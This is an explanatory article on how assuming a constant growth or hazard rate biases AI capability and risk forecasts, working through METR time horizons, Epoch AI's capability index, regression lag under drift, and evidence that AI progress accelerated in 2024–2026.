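# Bias in AI forecasts that assume a constant growth or hazard rate

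## What it means to assume a constant rate

AI forecasts often assume a constant rate, meaning that a rate of growth or risk stays the same throughout the forecast period. Forecasts of AI capabilities often extend the pace of past progress, such as a doubling every seven months, into the future. Forecasts of danger from AI often apply the same yearly chance of disaster to every year of the coming decades. If the true rate changes, the error adds up over time, so a forecast that seems accurate for next year can be badly wrong for 2040. If the rate moves mostly in one direction, the errors also fall mostly in one direction, which statisticians call bias.

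### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Savings at a fixed rate of interest do this, and so do bacteria, for as long as the food lasts. The growth rate is how fast the quantity multiplies, and doublings per year make a convenient unit for it. The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double, which is the inverse: something that doubles every seven months has a growth rate of 12/7, or about 1.7 doublings a year, and ends each year about 3.3 times as large as it began. With g for the growth rate and x(0) for the starting value,

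x(t) = x(0) × 2^(g·t)

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the multiplication into addition:

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x(0) + g·t

When a quantity grows at a constant rate g, its natural logarithm plotted against time is a straight line with slope g. People therefore often chart fast-growing quantities on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 500 to 1,000. If the line bends upward, the growth rate has risen, and if it bends downward, the rate has fallen, though the quantity may still be growing quickly.

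### Two measures of AI capability

Savings are measured in dollars, but AI capability has no natural unit, so forecasters must construct a scale before they can state its growth rate.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Its measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how it works. They assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, from one-second multiple-choice questions to projects of up to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of these and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts (an average that very long times distort less) as the length of the task. For 21 tasks they had to rely on researchers' estimates.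 Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times. Systems succeed less often as tasks get longer, and for each system the team fitted a curve to that decline:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, p is the chance of success, and β sets how sharply p falls as t increases. The time horizon h is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, because p is one half when t equals h, whatever the value of β. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes.

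As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes the tasks it completes several times faster than a person, so the horizon is not the time the AI spends working. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The test tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

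Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and found a nearly straight line, with horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. The straight line is therefore a pattern in the data rather than a result of the estimation method, and the method does not guarantee that the pattern will last.

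The other scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. A single benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) stops being useful once the best systems score near 100% on it, so Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks. Where the same systems have taken several tests, their scores show which tests are harder, and a system gets a higher index by doing well on the harder ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses average scores on each benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

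An ECI value means nothing alone. Epoch AI simply set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. What carries meaning is the slope: the index has equal steps by design, so a steeper line means faster progress. In effect ECI is already a kind of logarithmic scale. When Epoch launched it, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a straight line in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, keeps an internal version called AECI, which METR used when it studied the company, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

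Under a constant growth rate, equal multiples always take equal time, so the forecast is short arithmetic. The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or some 257 times as long, which is almost exactly eight doublings. At 218 days per doubling, these take 4.8 years, so AI would reach month-long tasks in late 2029. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the blogger foxphilip told policymakers to expect AI to manage a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. Going from a month to a year is a twelvefold increase, or about 3.6 doublings, which take a little over two years at seven months each.

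Progress soon outpaced the o1 line, which gives a horizon of about two and a half hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, was 12 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

### Hazard and survival

Forecasts of risk use a different kind of rate, the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a restaurant opens with 100 wine glasses and never replaces them, and every unbroken glass has the same 2% chance of breaking each week. About 98 glasses remain after the first week. In the second week, 2% of those 98 break, leaving about 96. About 60 remain after 25 weeks, and about 50 after 34.

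The survival probability is the chance that the event has not happened by a given time, here the chance that a given glass is still whole. If the hazard h is constant and acts continuously, survival after time t is

S(t) = e^(−h·t)

where e is about 2.718. This is exponential decay, the mirror image of exponential growth, and on a logarithmic scale it makes a straight line sloping down. A constant hazard does not mean a constant number of breakages, since the breakages dwindle along with the stock. It does mean that age makes no difference: a glass that has lasted a year is as likely to break next week as a new one. Few everyday hazards are so flat. A person's hazard of dying drops after infancy and then climbs through most of adult life.

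If the hazard of an AI catastrophe is a constant 2% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 25 years is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 39%. (If 2% is instead the probability over each whole year, the answer is just under 40%.) Adding up 2% for each of the 25 years would give 50%, which is too high because a later year's risk counts only if the earlier years passed safely. Over a century, the same hazard gives an 86% chance of catastrophe. Any constant hazard above zero makes the event nearly certain over a long enough period.

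The 2% yearly hazard has less evidence behind it than the 218-day doubling time. METR has a series of measurements to fit, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to count, so a yearly hazard of this kind is a judgement. In both cases, though, the calculation adds up the rate over the years. For growth, the total is the number of doublings, while for a hazard it determines the chance of survival.

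### Noise, drift and the wrong curve

A constant-rate forecast can fail in three ways that people often run together.

Noise is the mildest source of error. The true rate is fixed, but the forecaster has estimated it from a few imperfect readings. If the restaurant has 100 glasses and each has a steady 2% chance of breaking per week, no glasses will break in about one week in seven, and four or more will break in about one week in seven. A manager who estimated the rate from a single week could be far off, but a longer record reduces the error.

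Single measurements of the time horizon are very noisy. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 hours, an increase that would take more than two years if the time horizon doubled every seven months. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little with which to measure the upper limit of its ability. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

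The slope of the line is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the points on it are. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

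Drift is a real change in the rate over time. If the restaurant gets a rough new dishwasher or has a busy December, the hazard might go from 2% to 4%. A longer record can then make the estimate worse, because the older weeks reflect the old rate. Kwa and colleagues named three possible sources of drift in the time horizon. Training models to carry out long chains of actions could speed up growth, unless the gain is one-time. Limits on computing power could slow growth, and AI that does part of the work of AI research could speed it up. The usual error bars don't account for drift. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days per doubling, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, but they calculated that interval assuming a single rate throughout.

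If the assumed curve has the wrong shape, no value of the rate will make it fit. Suppose that every wash weakens a glass a little. Then the hazard rises with the glass's age, and no value of h makes e^(−h·t) fit. In capability forecasts, the usual worry is that growth follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. METR declined to fit one because it had seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Growth could also be faster than exponential. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to do everything human experts can, at the chosen success rate, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so the trend would have to become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself rises, before such a system arrived.

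Whether growth looks steady also depends on the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes differ very little in how hard they are for AI. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look identical on the chart. According to the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, modelling assumptions determine the size of ECI's steps, much as they do for IQ points.

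The distinction between drift and the wrong curve is blurry. An S-curve is exponential growth whose rate falls towards zero according to a rule, and a forecaster who knew the rule would write it into the formula. Drift is the better word when nobody has such a rule. In a short run of data, all three problems can look the same. A new system well above the line may be a lucky reading, a sign that progress has sped up, or an early stretch of a steeper curve. Lee concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

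### Why forecasters assume constancy anyway

Forecasters assume a constant rate mostly because they have so little data. The first METR paper covered only 11 frontier models, and a straight line on the logarithmic chart, which needs only two numbers, accounted for at least 96% of the variation. Kwa and colleagues thought a more flexible curve would more likely fit the noise in those 11 points than predict the next one. Models from 2024 alone suggested a doubling about every three months, but that was too little evidence to extrapolate from, so the team wrote a set of very short tasks that let them measure models back to 2019. The longer record gave a steadier estimate, but it also averaged six years into one number, which could easily hide a change in the rate during that period.

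A constant rate is also easy to state and check. Anyone can redo the o1 calculation on paper. The assumption is even more appealing for catastrophe risk, because forecasters with no events to count have no data on how the hazard changes from year to year.

In the 1960s Gordon Moore, later a cofounder of Intel, saw that the density of components on a computer chip was doubling about every year and predicted that it would continue to do so. This trend, known as Moore's law, held for more than 50 years, as The Indian Express recounts in *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and people now compare METR's chart with it. But the rate Moore predicted changed in 1975, when he revised the doubling time to two years.

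Kwa and colleagues treated a constant growth rate as uncertain. They calculated an 80% confidence interval about two years wide for when AI could complete month-long tasks, but said it left out future changes in the trend and the gap between their tasks and real work, which accounted for most of their uncertainty.

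## How an error in the growth rate becomes an error in the forecast

Suppose a quantity really grows at g doublings a year. A forecaster knows its present level exactly but assumes a rate of g + d. After t years the forecast is x(0) × 2^((g+d)·t) and the truth is x(0) × 2^(g·t). Dividing one by the other cancels the starting value and the true rate:

forecast / truth = 2^(d·t)

If the assumed growth rate is wrong by d doublings a year, the forecast is wrong by d·t doublings after t years, whether the trend is slow or fast. An error of half a doubling a year makes the forecast wrong by a factor of 1.4 after one year, 4 after four years and 32 after ten.

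An error in the starting level stays the same number of doublings however far ahead the forecast runs. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for errors in the human task times is 1.2 doublings. A rate error of half a doubling a year exceeds that after about two and a half years.

Random shocks add a further error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put shocks and rate errors into one formula for technologies whose costs fall roughly exponentially. In their model the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks are permanent, so a bad year is not made up later. If a forecaster estimates the rate from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast t years ahead is proportional to

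t + t²/m

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the error in the estimated rate. With five years of data, the two terms are equal at five years ahead, and at 20 years the rate error contributes four times as much as the shocks. Even if the true rate never changes, the rate error is the larger term whenever the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

### From levels to dates

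Many AI forecasts give a date instead of a level. At g doublings a year, N doublings take

T = N/g

years. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and has five doublings to go at a true rate of 2 a year, which takes 30 months. The table compares a forecaster who assumes the right rate with two who miss it by one doubling a year.

| Assumed rate | Forecast level after 30 months | Error in doublings | Forecast date of fifth doubling | Error in date |
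|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 5.7 | 2.5 too few | month 60 | 30 months late |
| 2 a year (true) | 32 | none | month 30 | none |
| 3 a year | 181 | 2.5 too many | month 20 | 10 months early |

The relative size of the errors from overestimating and underestimating the growth rate depends on whether the forecast is about a level, its logarithm or a date. In this example, the two errors are equal when measured in doublings. Overestimating the rate makes the forecast level wrong by 149, compared with 26 for underestimating it. The forecast date is wrong by 10 months if the rate is overestimated and 30 months if it is underestimated.

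The date errors are lopsided because N/g is a convex curve, which falls steeply at low growth rates and flattens out at high ones. Going from one doubling a year to two brings the fifth doubling forward by 30 months, while going from two to three brings it forward by only 10 more.

The gap between the true date and the forecast date, in years, is

N·d / (g·(g + d))

The denominator is the product of the true and assumed rates, so swapping them doesn't change the size of the date error. Low rates make that error large. In the table, assuming too low a rate gave the larger date error because the true rate stayed at 2 while the assumed rate varied. If the assumed rate is instead fixed at 2, the fifth doubling comes 30 months later than forecast when the true rate is 1 and 10 months earlier when it is 3, so assuming too high a rate gives the larger date error. The pattern for raw levels also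 reverses, and assuming too low a rate now gives the larger error. The true level is 149 above the forecast when the true rate is 3 and 26 below it when the true rate is 1.

The effect of an error also depends on whether it is measured in the growth rate or the doubling time. Forecasters often state their uncertainty as a range of doubling times. The time needed for N doublings is N times the doubling time, so equal errors either way in the doubling time move the forecast date equally either way. An error of three months either way in a six-month doubling time moves the fifth doubling by 15 months either way. Real ranges tend to fall between symmetry in the doubling time and symmetry in the growth rate. For example, METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. At the central estimate,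 the eight doublings from o1's horizon to a working month would take about 2.9 years. The fast end of the interval brings that forward by about six months, and the slow end pushes it back by about eight.

Slow growth rates delay the predicted date the most, so the width of a date forecast depends heavily on how much probability the forecaster gives to slow growth. Kwa and colleagues' two-year interval for month-long tasks was fairly narrow because they gave little probability to growth much slower than one doubling every eight months. On the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, the date moved earlier, to around 2027.

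If growth slows, a forecast that assumes a constant rate can be years too early. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so halving one halves the other. In its illustrative scenario, growth in computing power slows and AI becomes able to do month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that AI does not improve its own software fast enough to make up for the slower growth in computing power.

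An error of L doublings in the level also becomes an error of L/g years in the date, where g is the growth rate in doublings per year. The post *METR Time Horizons* considers what would happen if horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years, instead of every seven, and then went back to the old pace. Two years is enough for about 6.9 fast doublings or 3.4 slow ones, so horizons would end up about 3.4 doublings ahead, a factor of roughly ten. At seven months each, those doublings take two years, so every later milestone would arrive two years early. If the fast pace continued, the same factor of ten would amount to only one year of growth.

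### When the rate drifts

So far the true rate has stayed fixed. The simplest kind of drift is a rate that changes by the same amount, c, every year. If t counts years from today, b is today's rate and a is the logarithm of today's level, then

log₂ x(t) = a + b·t + c·t²/2

and the rate at time t is b + c·t.

A forecaster can't observe b directly. The usual method is to draw the best-fitting straight line through the logarithms of the past W years of data and read off its slope. If the data points are evenly spaced, that slope is

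b − c·W/2

which is the true rate at the middle of the window, W/2 years ago.

A short proof uses a theorem from the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024). The slope of the fitted line is an average of the slopes between every pair of data points, each weighted by the squared distance between the two points. On this curve, the slope between two points equals the true rate halfway between them. With evenly spaced data, every pair has a mirror image on the other side of the window's centre, with the same weight and a midpoint equally far from the centre. The average is therefore the true rate at the centre.

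Other curves produce the same lag. Shlomo Yitzhaki proved in 1996 that the slope of a fitted line is a weighted average of the curve's slope at each point (Kunievsky 2025, *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*). The weights peak at the mean date of the data and fall to zero at both edges. For evenly spaced data, the middle fifth of the window gets about 30% of the weight and the most recent tenth gets less than 3%, so the fitted slope barely moves when the rate first changes.

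According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rate doubled overnight in October 2025 and that the data are evenly spaced. Fitting a straight line to all the data from March 2024 to October 2026 gives the last 12 months only a third of the weight, so the slope is about 1.3 times the old rate, although the true rate is now twice the old one.

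METR's estimates show faster growth as the window gets shorter. Its revised doubling time is 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A rising growth rate would produce this pattern because shorter windows have later midpoints, but shorter windows also give noisier estimates.

To turn the lag into a forecast error, start from today's true level and project the fitted slope t years ahead. The forecast adds (b − c·W/2)·t doublings, while the truth adds b·t + c·t²/2. The forecast therefore falls short by

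c·(W·t + t²)/2 doublings

Suppose the growth rate is 2 doublings a year today and rises by 1 each year. A constant rate fitted to the past two years is 1 doubling a year, so the forecast for the next year is 1 doubling. Actual growth is 2.5 doublings, because the rate climbs from 2 to 3 during the year. The forecast is too low by 1.5 doublings, or a factor of 2.8.

This shortfall has two parts:

- **The stale estimate**, c·W·t/2. In the example it is 1 doubling, because the fitted line shows last year's rate. Someone who somehow learned today's rate could remove it.
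- **Future change**, c·t²/2. This is the other half doubling. It would remain even if the forecaster knew today's rate exactly, because the rate goes on changing after the forecast.

The stale estimate causes more of the error when the forecast horizon is shorter than the estimation window, and future change causes more when it is longer. Four years ahead, the same drift produces an error of 4 doublings through the stale estimate and 8 through future change. By then the rate would have reached 6 doublings a year, and no one should expect c to stay constant for that long. The error from future change grows with the square of the time ahead, whereas the error from a fixed mistake in the rate grows only in proportion to it. Farmer and Lafond make the same point about squared errors, which can easily grow faster than the square of the time ahead if the rate itself varies.

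If the growth rate is falling, the forecast is too high instead of too low. With c = −1 and everything else the same, the fitted slope is 3 doublings a year, but actual growth over the next year is 1.5 doublings. The error is 1.5 doublings, again a factor of 2.8.

The errors in the dates are not symmetric. In the rising case, five doublings take about 21 months, but the forecast gives 60. In the falling case, the forecast gives 20 months, but the growth rate reaches zero after two years, when the quantity has doubled only twice, so it never doubles a fifth time. A real trend might flatten out more gently, but overestimating the growth rate of a slowing trend can still make a forecast date wrong by any amount.

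These figures assume that the forecaster starts from today's true level. Extending the fitted line instead adds a further error, because a straight line fitted to an upward-bending curve lies below the curve at its ends. At today's date the gap is c·W²/12. In the rising example this is a third of a doubling, which raises the total error to a factor of about 3.6. Farmer and Lafond start their forecasts from the latest observation instead of the fitted line, and found this more accurate on average, especially for short forecasts. This works less well if the latest observation is as noisy as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which has an interval spanning 3.7 doublings.

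### Uncertainty about a constant rate

A forecaster may be sure that the rate is constant but unsure what it is. A single forecast calculated from the average of the possible rates then gives neither the average level nor the average date that those rates imply.

Suppose the quantity with five doublings to go is equally likely to grow at 1, 2 or 3 doublings a year. At the average rate of 2, it reaches 32 times its starting level after 30 months. The three possible levels at that point are 5.7, 32 and 181 times the starting level, and their average is 73. The fifth doubling could come at month 60, 30 or 20. The average of these dates is nearly month 37, but the average rate gives month 30.

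The average level makes progress look faster than the average rate does, and the average date makes it look slower. Both are correct averages, because the fast case dominates the levels and the slow case dominates the dates. The general rule is Jensen's inequality, which holds that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Both 2^(g·t) and N/g are convex in g. (So is the survival probability under a constant hazard, which makes survival likelier than the average hazard suggests.)

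If the possible growth rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the mean level after t years exceeds the level at the mean rate by about 0.35·σ²·t² doublings. If σ is half a doubling a year, the mean level is about 4.5 times the level at the mean rate after five years and about 400 times after ten.

Financial economists found the same effect in the dot-com boom. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, Pastor and Veronesi (2004) considered a share priced at 50 times its dividend, for investors who require a 20% return. In the standard formula, the price-to-dividend ratio is 1/(r − g), where r is the required return and g is here the dividend's yearly growth rate. If investors know the growth rate, it has to be 18% to justify the price, but if they think it is equally likely to be anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of 13.06%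 is enough.

Pastor and Veronesi used this to argue that the high prices of technology shares need not have been a bubble. The example also shows how fragile a mean can be. At the top of that range, about 19.99%, the formula gives a price thousands of times the dividend, so much of the mean comes from a small probability of values just below 20%.

In the worst case, the mean forecast eventually moves against the likely trend. Suppose a technology's cost halves every two years, and the estimated rate has a standard error of 0.2 halvings a year. The chance that the cost trend is rising is under 1%. Yet the mean forecast starts to rise after about 18 years, because the few cases with rising costs eventually outweigh all the others. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost for this reason, and because the median, unlike the mean, does not require an estimate of the variance.

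The mean date has a similar weakness. The post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that any chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks) never arrives makes its mean arrival date infinite or undefined. In the growth formula, AGI never arrives if the rate is zero. The post also notes that published forecasts usually give the median, the date by which arrival becomes more likely than not.

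A median also avoids the trouble with averages, because the same case is the median whether the cases are ranked by rate, level or date. In the example, that case has a rate of 2, a level of 32 and a date of month 30, and raising the fastest rate from 3 to 10 changes none of these. The median is therefore the safer summary when the range of possible rates is wide, when the event might never happen, or when a forecaster wants to convert between levels and dates consistently. The mean is better when the total across the possible cases matters, as it does for an insurer whose losses grow with the level and who must count the case that ends at 181.

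A median alone doesn't show how spread out the possible dates are. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* describes the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a coauthor of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. An even spread of growth rates produces dates with the same kind of long tail, as in the example of months 20, 30 and 60, though a forecast like Kokotajlo's reflects many other considerations.

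Taking the median of several candidate growth rates does not correct for drift. If every candidate comes from a window centred a year or more in the past, and the rate has risen since, all the candidates are likely to be too low, and so is their median.

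## Has AI capability grown at a steady rate?

The lag in a fitted trend matters only if the growth rate has changed. Most measurements suggest that the growth rate of AI capability has risen. The best systems began to improve faster in 2024, when companies started to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Anthropic's models seem to have begun improving faster in late 2025. The size of the increase is much less certain, and it depends heavily on whose models a forecaster counts and which scale they use to measure capability.

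### METR's time horizons

In March 2025, METR estimated that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It found that an exponential fit the data much better than a straight line in hours, and better than a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. New models seemed to keep to the same pace for the rest of 2025.

In January 2026 METR rebuilt the test. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more went from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 models and refitted the trend.

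| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The match since 2019 is less reassuring than it looks because METR did not remeasure the oldest models. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 have the same horizons in both columns, which keeps the early end of the line in the same place.

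Both sets of tasks give shorter doubling times for more recent periods, so the new tasks did not create the speed-up, but they did make it look larger. Since 2023, the growth rate is 26% higher on the new tasks than on the old ones. (METR gives the difference as 20% because it compares doubling times.) A few models account for most of the difference. On the new tasks, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

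METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only the newest models get far on these tasks, so a systematic error in the estimates would change the slope of the trend instead of shifting the whole line. ErnestScribbler's check suggests that the effect is modest, since errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The choice of tasks has had a larger effect.

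METR has few usable measurements for 2026. The last entry in its update log, from 8 May, added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview together with the warning about horizons above 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have no published horizon. The measurements just before the May entry are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, ten weeks later, had one of 12 hours. Taken at face value, these imply a doubling every two months, but the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes and overlaps with the very wide one for Opus 4.6.

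The post *METR Time Horizons* finds a doubling about every 3.5 months in recent models, but describes growth in the 80% horizon (the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time) as a temporary burst. By that account, progress stalled after GPT-4, was fast while companies scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and returned to its earlier rate after o3. METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar. With so few recent data points, both descriptions are defensible.

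### The 2024 break in Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests. Epoch AI found a breakpoint in April 2024, after which the best score on the index rose 90% faster than before. It also found that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster after October 2024.

In more recent data from Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, against 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. The rise since the break has been very even. The top score rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months from OpenAI's o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 12.5 points in the 10 months from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, which is about 15 points a year in both periods. On this index, a forecaster who fitted a constant rate to 2023 and early 2024 would have been badly wrong, while one who started from late 2024 would have done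 well so far.

The slow rate before the break depends on few models, though. Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, scored only 0.3 points above GPT-4, which was nearly a year older. GPT-4 was unusually strong for its date, and hardly anyone improved on it for a year, so almost any later rate looks fast by comparison.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful test of the 2024 break. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code under tight limits. In the table, y is the score and t is the number of years since the first observation.

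| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + b·t | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and for the rest | constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | one line, or a line with one breakpoint | constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t·(b + c·ln t) | rises, by less each year |
| Quadratic | y = a + b·t + c·t² | rises by the same amount each year |
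| Power law | y = a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises, at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(c·t) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI had already taken the logarithm of METR's measure, so the single line means a constant doubling time. The exponential would mean that the number of doublings per year grows exponentially.

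A curve with more parameters will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It used expanding-window cross-validation, fitting each curve to the early data only, with at least four or five points, and measuring how far its predictions fell from the later data. It then added one observation at a time to the early data, refitting and measuring again each time. Epoch AI had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors within six months of the cutoff. It also dropped observations in turn to check whether any one of them had determined which curve came out ahead.

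It also prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a new record, one used only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two turned the records into daily values. One of the daily versions guards against making companies appear to progress faster just because they release models more often. The broad conclusions were the same with all four.

Other fits clearly outperformed the single line on ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning split, which has a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared and then a slope about two to three times as steep, gave the best forecasts across the three. Several of the curves that bend upward also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine the current growth rate. Part of the split's success also comes from hindsight, because it requires sorting the models into two groups, and nobody forecasting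 AI progress before September 2024 would have divided them that way.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line forecast it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting companies have not been training for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

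### Anthropic's models since late 2025

Anthropic tests for acceleration by fitting one line to the AECI scores of its best models up to some date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one. This slope ratio is 1 when progress is steady. The published estimates kept rising in 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report released with the model) put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7.

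METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the highest of these estimates, that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

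The interval covers only the uncertainty within a single analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analytical choices, so at least one reasonable-looking analysis shows almost no speed-up. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

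METR judges that the pace of AI progress on clearly specified tasks has about doubled, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The people who made this judgement had also seen a good deal of unpublished evidence. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, attributes the estimate to most of the project's staff and mentions considerable disagreement within the team.

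Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep other developers from using the information to speed up. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The AECI slope is therefore the main number the public can examine, but METR did not rely on it alone.

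Anthropic's August risk report seems to have understated the acceleration, and METR said that it did. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Infobae reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. They strongly affect the fitted slope because they are at the end of the line, where a point has the most influence. Someone who tracks only public releases would therefore see a change in rate even later than the lag in the fitted line alone would cause.

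### A jump or a steeper slope

A model far above the trend may be a one-off jump, after which growth continues at the old rate, or the start of faster growth.

The question of whether AI capability grows at a steady rate came up in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had fitted a line to its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error. At that point, a forecaster could reasonably have kept the old slope and treated Mythos Preview as an outlier, perhaps because it came from a new and larger family of models.

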